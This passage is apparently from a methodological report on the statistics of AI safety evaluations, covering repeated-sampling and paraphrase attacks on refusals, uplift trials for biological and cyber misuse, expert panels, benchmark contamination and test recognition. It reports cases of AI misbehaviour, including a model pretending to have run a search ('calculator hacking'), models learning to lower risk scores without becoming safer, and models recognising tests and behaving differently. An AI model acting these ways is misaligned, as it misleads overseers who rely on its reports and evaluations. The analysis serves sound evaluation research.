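If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a failure, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, since 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63. After 520 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.57% per attempt, and at that rate someone with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. A company would need 5,841 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%.

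This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If 1% of requests always worked and the rest never did, repeating a request would gain an attacker nothing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how far repetition helps in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests that were not specially worded to get round refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. The share for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

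Repetition also separated models that had looked equal. Qwen2.5-7B started at the same 1.6% as Llama-3.1-8B but reached only 63.9%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a method for running the same prompts many times. It also warns that models with comparable benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at deployment scale.

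Attackers can also reword a request. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Finding no failures with one wording may therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe with other wordings.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) calls for reporting results at attempt counts fixed in advance. An auditor could ask for the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. If the company suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, the rate after ten may be the most relevant, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

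### Positive controls

A test can also find no failures because it misses them. If it detects only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(ns), and there is no bound if s is zero. For example, if a test that detects a quarter of failures finds none in 520 trials, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% instead of 0.57%.

To measure s, the probability that a test detects a fault or ability that is present, a laboratory needs a positive control, which is a model known to have that fault or ability. If the test doesn't find it in the control, not finding it in the new model is no evidence that it's absent. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the fault.

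The company also needs to know how often the test breaks an acceptable model. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds by 9 to 1 towards the model being acceptable. Shifting the odds that far between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures. If the campaign also broke 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one would shift the odds by only 1.5 to 1, even though the campaign still breaks 90% of unsafe models.

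Positive controls have sampling error too, and when a test misses none of them, the rule for zero failures gives a lower bound on its detection rate. If a test detects the fault in ten controls out of ten, the lower 95% bound is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. If it detects the fault in one out of one, the lower bound is 5%.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have published a null result that depends on such a control. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misaligned behaviour. They concluded that any such type occurred in at most 0.00286% of cases, or about 1 in 35,000.

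They reached this figure by assuming that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and an overall error of 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each type. A behaviour with 20 expected cases has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The arithmetic is correct, and the result is more cautious than the rule of three, which would give about 1 in 233,000.

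The weak point is the assumption of perfect detection. The only evidence for it is that the method would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about, and they call the evidence limited. If the audit recognised only one case in five and needed ten recognised cases to identify a new type, the limit would rise to about 1 in 7,000.

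### Two zeros in GPT-5.4's safety report

OpenAI's 2026 safety report on GPT-5.4 gives the model's failure rates on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI chose because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The failure rate for extremist content was 0.0%, the same as for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues compared these results with the models' behavior after release, when GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses, up from 0.8 for GPT-5.2.

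Williams and colleagues give the test result as a percentage, without the number of prompts. Zero failures on 100 prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and zero on 1,000 prompts with a rate of up to 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 4.6 in 100,000 would take about 65,000 prompts. The test result was therefore compatible with the failure rate in use, and with a rate many times higher. It supports a claim that failures were uncommon on this kind of prompt, but it could not show that GPT-5.4 was no worse than its predecessor.

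The other zero suggests that more of these unrepresentative prompts might not have been enough. On non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, but the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Perhaps the newer model had learned to handle the known hard cases but still failed on others.

The rates in use come from an AI grader, which can flag harmless responses by mistake. If it did this once in every 20,000 harmless responses, those errors alone would produce 5 apparent failures per 100,000. An auditor would want people to check the flagged responses before relying on rates this low.

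### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since a company can't run billions of trials before release, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. One way, called importance sampling, is to make the failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

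The researchers checked the method only on requests that had produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. Its estimates of much lower rates, some below one in a billion, are untested. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

Importance sampling estimates the risk from a given request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely the worst request in a set much larger than the test set is to cause a failure. They first measured this probability for each test request, which can be informative even when no failure occurs. They then looked at how fast it rises among the riskiest requests.

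For example, suppose the tenth riskiest of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest has a 1 in 150 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −10 and −5, so the logarithm halved as requests became ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have an 8% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 29% chance. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten riskiest requests, with the score −log(−log p) on one axis, where p is a request's failure probability, and the logarithm of the share of requests above that score on the other.

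In tests of misuse, forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes in the main test, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was under 2 percentage points. Such errors can still matter when a model handles billions of requests.

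The method did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050. That is only about eight times as many prompts, but the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

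They explain that the line can fail in two ways. The risk may rise faster among rare requests than the line predicts, or the larger set may contain a dangerous kind of request that is missing from the sample. Fitting the line more carefully cannot reveal the missing kind. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source, and acknowledged that adversaries may change their requests in response to the model. Angell and colleagues also reported accurate worst-case forecasts, but they split paraphrases of the same requests at random between the two sets, so nearly every request in the larger set had a paraphrase in the smaller one.

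Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risks follow the line used for the forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They point out that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so an auditor should be cautious about accepting such a forecast without other tests.

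OpenAI measures common failures more directly, by replaying recent conversations with the new model writing the responses and counting how often they go wrong. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several models. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases that could be compared, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

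For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest miss was calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

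Sample size is a harder limit. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of a million conversations.

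## Trials with people and ratings by experts

A company can run thousands of prompts through a model overnight. But to learn how much the model would help a person do something dangerous, the company also has to watch people use it, and these trials normally have ten or twelve participants.

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the potential misusers and randomly assign them to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone gets the same task and amount of time, and graders who don't know who had the model mark the results. The estimate of uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores. Because the assignment is random, any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance, and the confidence interval allows for it.

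The uplift estimate depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A comparison with the previous model would usually give a smaller figure, since it measures only what the new release adds.

### Finding no difference and excluding one

The power of a trial is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if the true difference is a given size. With two groups of ten, power reaches 80% only when the true difference is about 1.3 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group.) That is a very large effect, since the average person with the model would outscore 90% of the people without it. If the model raised scores by half a standard deviation, a trial of this size would miss the effect more than four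 times in five. Detecting it with 80% power would take 64 people per group.

A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't help. For stronger evidence, the company has to name a margin, which is the smallest uplift that would matter, and show that the true uplift is below it. In an equivalence test, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin on both sides of zero. A non-inferiority test applies the margin on only one side. Medical researchers use it to show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. A rule-out claim is also one-sided, because a model that makes attackers do worse is not a problem.

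Suppose two groups of ten people get the same average score. The 95% interval for the uplift still extends 0.94 standard deviations either side of zero, so the trial rules out an uplift of one standard deviation but not one of half that size. If the model gives no help, a trial needs about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of half a standard deviation, the same number it would need to detect an uplift of that size.

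### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Of the participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers, and 76 had only the internet.

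The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and an independent statistician assigned the groups. Only two coordinators on the staff knew who was in which group. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models may have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

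The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.15. The trial did not exclude that ratio, which lies inside the interval for the ratio. It did exclude the planned gain of 22 percentage points, because the interval for the difference in rates runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The ratio probably matters more for safety. If many people try and few succeed, a model that doubles the success rate still doubles the number of successful attackers.

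The trial had so little power because completion was much rarer than expected. At the rates they observed, Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To recover some information, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. That result would pass a non-inferiority test with a threefold margin and fail one with a twofold margin, but nobody had set a margin, and the researchers note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered.

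Partial progress was more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These are far from 22 independent results, because the same people passed through successive steps. However, a separate analysis of how far people got estimated an 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. An auditor should be wary of this second comparison, because people chose whether to keep attending and the researchers tested several tasks.

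Trials of computer-based tasks have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold, which is still a large and clear effect. This increase is also above the upper limit in the laboratory trial, so low power may not fully explain the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions, and that some skills are easier to learn from a video. Both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

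In cybersecurity, the research organisation RAND gave half its participants AI tools and compared them with the other half at several skill levels. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that uplift estimates for complete operations were mostly not statistically significant, and summarises this as "limited evidence of uplift". The phrase is accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake it for evidence that uplift is limited. Splitting participants by skill also makes each comparison less sensitive. With three equal groups, the smallest reliably detectable effect in each would be about 1.7 times as large as in the whole sample.

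### The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's trial for Mythos Preview was much smaller and tested only planning. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of the 18 failures (10%).

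The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. None had fewer than two, and at most two people had fewer than four. Even if the scores were as spread out as these facts allow, the 95% interval would run from about 2.7 to 5.9, so the result is clearly on one side of the benchmark despite the small sample.

The benchmark is harder to defend. Anthropic links it to the procedure already being published, but doesn't explain why the line is at 10% rather than 5% or 20%. It could have used specialists who have carried out the procedure as a positive control. If their protocols averaged one failure under the same rubric, a benchmark of 1.8 would be close to specialist work, but if they averaged four, the group with the model would already be at the specialists' level.

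An average is also an odd measure of this risk, since an attacker needs only one protocol that works. If critical failures occurred at random, a group averaging 1.8 per protocol would produce a protocol with none about one time in six, so some people might produce one before the group's average reached the benchmark. None of the 12 biologists did, but up to 22% of similar people still could. Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. The result mattered little because the trial concerned known weapons, for which Anthropic was already relying on safeguards.

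The comparisons between groups are weaker than the comparison with the benchmark. Ten people using the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures, so Mythos Preview appears to have reduced the average by 2.3. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for this reduction would run from 0.5 to 4.1 failures. With a standard deviation of 3, the interval would include zero.

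An earlier trial is a reason to treat the apparent improvement of 2.3 failures with caution. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the people using Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but Anthropic acknowledges that the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three. Differences between the participants or chance could also explain the result. If such factors can shift an average by a whole failure, they could also account for part of the improvement. An auditor would want to know how Anthropic assigned people to each group, and whether the same graders marked all the protocols without knowing which model the writer had used.

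Anthropic also found that 12 people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The trial is good evidence that the model helped, but it probably overestimates how much, because with groups this small, only an observed difference of more than about one standard deviation would be significant.

In five further runs, the model wrote the protocol alone and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. These runs help to check that the participants weren't holding the model back. But all the groups worked on the same procedure, so adding participants would make the result for that procedure more precise without showing how much the model helps with other procedures.

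In a companion trial, ten biologists tried to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have treated a single plan as notable if graders found it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. This rule is more cautious than judging by the average, but ten people are too few to make it reliable. If one in ten such biologists could write a plan of that kind, a trial of ten would still produce none 35% of the time.

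No plan met the standard. Anthropic contrasts this with its weapons specialists, who consistently produced largely feasible scenarios in a separate exercise. The specialists rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, while outside graders judged the biologists' plans, so the contrast doesn't show that the graders would have recognised a feasible plan. The trial also had no group working without the model, so "uplift" here is the graders' judgement, not a measured difference between groups.

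### Panels of experts

Much of the evidence on whether a model could help develop new biological weapons comes from experts who work with the model and then rate it from 0 to 4. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided in advance that top scores from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a meaningful signal that the model might have the more dangerous ability. "Over a dozen" experts took part, and none gave a 4.

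If the panel was a random sample of 12 suitable experts, the 95% upper bound on the share who would give a 4 is 22%. That is below a third, so the result supports the conclusion. For a panel of three, the bound is 63%. The table shows this bound and how often a panel would trigger the rule if half of all suitable experts would give the model a 4.

| Panel size | Top scores needed | Upper bound if nobody gives one | Chance of triggering the rule if half of all experts would |
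|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 13% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 86% |
| 12 | 4 | 22% | 93% |
| 24 | 8 | 12% | 97% |

A panel needs at least eight experts to exclude a third. With three experts, the rule requires all of them to give the top score, so even in this extreme case it would fail to trigger seven times in eight. With two experts, it could never trigger. Anthropic used two experts to test Mythos Preview for chemical weapons, so the rule couldn't have worked there if the company meant it to apply to chemistry separately.

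Three chemists gave ratings for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold for new weapons. But it notes that the whole verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, and urges Anthropic to recruit more.

Recruiting more experts would help less if they use the scale differently. The three chemists disagreed widely about Mythos 5.1, perhaps because the model was more useful for some scenarios than for others, or because the chemists had different standards. Averaging their scores can't separate these explanations. It would help if every expert also rated the same few transcripts in addition to their own, because differences on the shared transcripts could come only from the raters.

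Having the same person rate both models avoids part of this problem, for the same reason that pairing helps with test items. Anthropic reports that biologists who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or lower. Their ratings are better evidence that little changed than medians from two different panels would be, although raters may still expect more of a newer model.

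Experts may also be poor judges of how much a model would help someone else. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it was most helpful in the areas the user knew least about. One of them warned that this impression could arise because people miss errors outside their own field. If so, novices would get less help than they believed, which fits what happened in the Active Site laboratory.

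### Estimates of what people could have done without the model

Most participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise described earlier, including 81% in one scenario, said they could not have finished in time without the model. None of the people asked had tried the task without it, so they were guessing, which is a bigger problem than sampling error.

The Active Site trial gives some idea of how such guesses go wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Hong and colleagues found similar frustration and effort in both groups, so the AI users were probably not just tired of the work.

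The guesses about Mythos 5.2 could be too high because participants underestimate what they could do with a search engine, or because the task was designed with a model in mind. They could also be too low if some participants didn't notice how much the model had done for them. A small trial with a control group would settle the question, since a large effect can be detected with few people. If 81% of people can't finish without the model and everyone can with it, a trial with eight people in each group would find a significant difference about 95% of the time.

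The graders made a similar guess. They estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the safety report as quoted by Mowshowitz. The rise may be real, but it could also reflect more ambitious submissions or different graders. None of the reports has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which means much of the time saved went into plans that the graders didn't expect to work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold for new weapons, but complains that the company doesn't say what number would have crossed it.

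In Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.1, a null result made the model look more dangerous. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model "largely overcome the expertise gap".

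This is an equivalence claim, and five teams are too few to support it. Two of five teams can be chosen in ten ways, so the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. No ranking could therefore have shown a significant advantage for specialists. One generalist team did outscore a specialist team on every measure, so this can happen, but one case doesn't show how often. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show that the model closed the gap, which may have been small for this task to begin with. Seven of nine participants thought the task was impossible without the model, but that is again a guess.

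### Trials at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic gets most of the scrutiny in this section partly because it publishes the most. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Two groups of ten would have had less power, but the trial was still too small to exclude a moderate effect.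 GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models.

Google's nearest counterpart to Anthropic's trials is its research on whether AI can harmfully change people's beliefs and behaviour, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as the foundation for its manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro. For biological and chemical weapons, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* identifies scenarios of uplift from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and the company's own judgement, and calls the estimates of harm "highly uncertain". That is candid, but a survey records what experts think the uplift would be rather than measuring it. An auditor can find faults in Anthropic's trials because Anthropic reported them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a company that reports none has done better.

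### Why companies keep their trials small

Companies have practical reasons for using so few people. Only a small number of specialists can judge work on dangerous pathogens, and a model's release may be weeks away. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies "can take months to plan and run". The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Two of the models its participants used were released during the trial, and all the models they used are now well behind the frontier.

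Even small trials can take too long to run on the final version of a model. Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because the trials needed more time, and relied on automated tests to argue that the released model had comparable abilities. A trial with 64 people per group might precisely measure the effect of a model that the company has already replaced.

Companies can also reply that focusing on the number of participants ignores the most useful evidence, which is experts' explanations of why a plan fails. Experts repeatedly said that Mythos Preview preferred complicated approaches to simple ones, stated guesses with too much confidence, and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. When graders and experts who worked separately notice the same flaw, it probably isn't a quirk of one session. Such findings also suggest what to look for in the next model.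 Even a small trial can show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one credible plan would be enough.

This is a good argument for running small trials, but a weaker one for using them to rule out an ability. A weakness that appears in most sessions may be absent in a few, and a skilled user may learn to work around it. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview reached largely feasible plans despite its flaws.

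A company could improve these trials with little extra work. It could state beforehand how much uplift would matter, and report every participant's score so that outsiders can calculate a confidence interval. If it also kept the task, time limit and graders the same for each model, it could reuse its comparison groups. Anthropic had 11 people without a model in its trial of Opus 4.5 and six in its later trial of Mythos Preview. Under identical conditions, it could have compared the Mythos Preview group with all 17, which would have reduced the standard error of the difference by about a quarter without recruiting anyone else.

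## Tests the model has seen and tests it recognises

A company can run automated tests on every snapshot of a model because they don't require recruiting anyone. But a score can mislead if the training data contained test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. A score can also mislead if the model infers that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This second problem, test recognition, can arise even with unpublished questions.

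### How test items reach a model

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of a question and its answer. It may instead contain a paraphrase, such as a translation or the same problem with different numbers. A leaked solution can help even if the question never appears. For example, a software project's release notes may describe the change that a coding test asks for. A model with web access can also look up an answer during the test, which inflates the score in the same way, though it isn't strictly contamination.

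A company can look for exact copies of test questions by searching its training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, such as 13 words in a row. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and it raises false alarms when a question quotes a well-known text. Outsiders usually can't run it because companies keep their training data private.

Marker strings, also called canary strings, are meant to keep tests out of training data. Test writers put a unique random string in every file, and model developers leave out any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included at least one of the files. But someone who copies a question into a forum post may not copy the string, and a model that can't reproduce it may still have learned the answers.

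Testers can avoid the problem by using fresh items, written after the model's training data ends. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May 2026, on 49 mathematics problems released in June. A company can also compare scores on old and fresh items. A lower score on the fresh items suggests contamination, but they may just be harder, so testers should also give both sets to an older model that could have seen neither. They also need enough items. If a model scores 90% on 200 old questions and 80% on 49 fresh ones, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −2 to 22 points.

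Testers can also look for signs of memorisation, such as a model reciting a question when given its identification number. Such signs are strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

To keep models from looking up answers online, Anthropic blocks web pages known to discuss the test. When it ran Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, it also had another model read every transcript, and it marked confirmed cases of looked-up answers as wrong. Marking them wrong is reasonable for a benchmark of general ability, but in a test of dangerous ability it could understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved the problem without the page. Running the item again with the page blocked would be safer.

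### The direction of the error

Contamination raises scores, which can make a safety claim too easy or too hard to reach, depending on what the score measures. Suppose a company will add protections if a model passes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model can really do 40% of them, but it has memorised a fifth of the test and gets all of those items right. Its score will be 0.8 × 40% + 20%, or 52%, which is a false alarm. Contamination on a test like this therefore makes the company less likely to rule out a dangerous capability by mistake.

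Seeing a test of refusal or honesty in training can make a model look safer than it is. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests, but has learned to refuse the half of the test it saw in training, its measured failure rate will be 5%. Anthropic used the public part of a test called MASK to measure how often Opus 5 contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and gave a 95% confidence interval based on 904 prompts. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that the model, or an earlier model that helped write its training data, had already seen the prompts. An auditor should ask for the score on private prompts of the same kind.

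Even in tests of dangerous abilities, contamination can lead a company to underestimate risk. If it inflated the previous model's score, a more capable new model may look no better, and the company might wrongly conclude that the old safety argument still applies.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model must fix a reported problem, and it succeeds only if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in August 2024 and used it to follow progress in autonomous software engineering, which it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February.

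One reason was faulty checks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 26, they tested for features that the task description never mentioned. If none of the 82 tasks can be passed honestly, the highest score a model could get without cheating would be about 84%.

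The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew from the project's release history when the parameter had appeared. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination could account for a gain of that size. This doesn't prove that it did, since some of the passes may have been lucky guesses, and earlier models may have passed some of the tasks too.

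To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the task description or the original fix for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number. GPT-5 had been given the correct answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The published account gives examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorised, so readers cannot use it to correct a score.

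Marker strings could not have solved this, because the fixes were in public code and release notes before anyone made them into a test. Contamination makes a model look like a better programmer than it is, while faulty checks make it look worse. Faulty checks are the more dangerous of the two for a rule-out claim about AI research.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer signs of memorisation and no complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The research group Epoch AI labels the older test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but Anthropic's July safety report for Opus 5 still had a section on the test.

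### What "unpublished" guarantees

Anthropic's recent biology tests avoid public material. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied two tasks in which a model predicts how biological sequences will behave. In one of them, the model also designs new sequences. Because the test sequences are unpublished, Anthropic has "high confidence" that contamination doesn't affect the results.

That is a good reason to trust the first use of a test. After repeated use, "unpublished" means only that the items are not on the public web. At least five Claude models have attempted one of the tasks. If each made eight attempts in each of five conditions, that would be 200 attempts, each leaving a transcript on Anthropic's computers. If those transcripts enter a later model's training data, the test is contaminated even though it is still unpublished. The other task has an extra condition in which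 models read eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, so the company also has written accounts of which approaches scored well.

Dyno gives some protection by grading the work itself. In the first of these tasks, a model can submit its predictions only once, so it can't work out the answers by trial and error. Developers sometimes see the answers to private tests. Anthropic corrected some of the reference answers in RiemannBench, a private set of 25 mathematics problems, and it could hardly have done so without seeing them.

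Contamination would have made Opus 5 look more dangerous, so Anthropic's rule-out claim for new biological weapons does not depend on the sequences being new to the model. An auditor should find out how often the company has used a private test of honesty or refusal and whether the transcripts can end up in training data. The company could also hold back some test items and use each only once.

### Measuring test recognition

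Contamination and test recognition can occur separately. A model may have memorised an answer without noticing that it is being tested, or recognise that a scenario is artificial without having seen it before. Testers measure recognition in three main ways. They count how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, or look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

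Williams and colleagues measured the table's rates for GPT-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research, and Anthropic published the institute's findings. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's analysis, as summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest.

| Model and tests | Measure of recognition | In tests | In real use |
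|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, alignment tests | Mentions being in a test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2, alignment tests | Reasons about how graders or overseers work | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |
| GPT-5.2, all traditional tests | Separate copy, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Opus 5, sabotage tests | Mentions being in a test | 9.8% and 2.8% | Not given |
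| Opus 5, sabotage tests | Tells test from real use in a pair, when asked | 95% correct (chance is 50%) | Not applicable |
| Mythos Preview, main behaviour tests | Internal activity suggests recognition | About 29% | Not given |

The rates differ so much because they measure different things. Mentions are a lower bound on recognition. The share that a model classifies correctly when asked is closer to an upper bound, because asking prompts the model to look for clues. GPT-5.2's clues were often obvious, such as exam-style wording.

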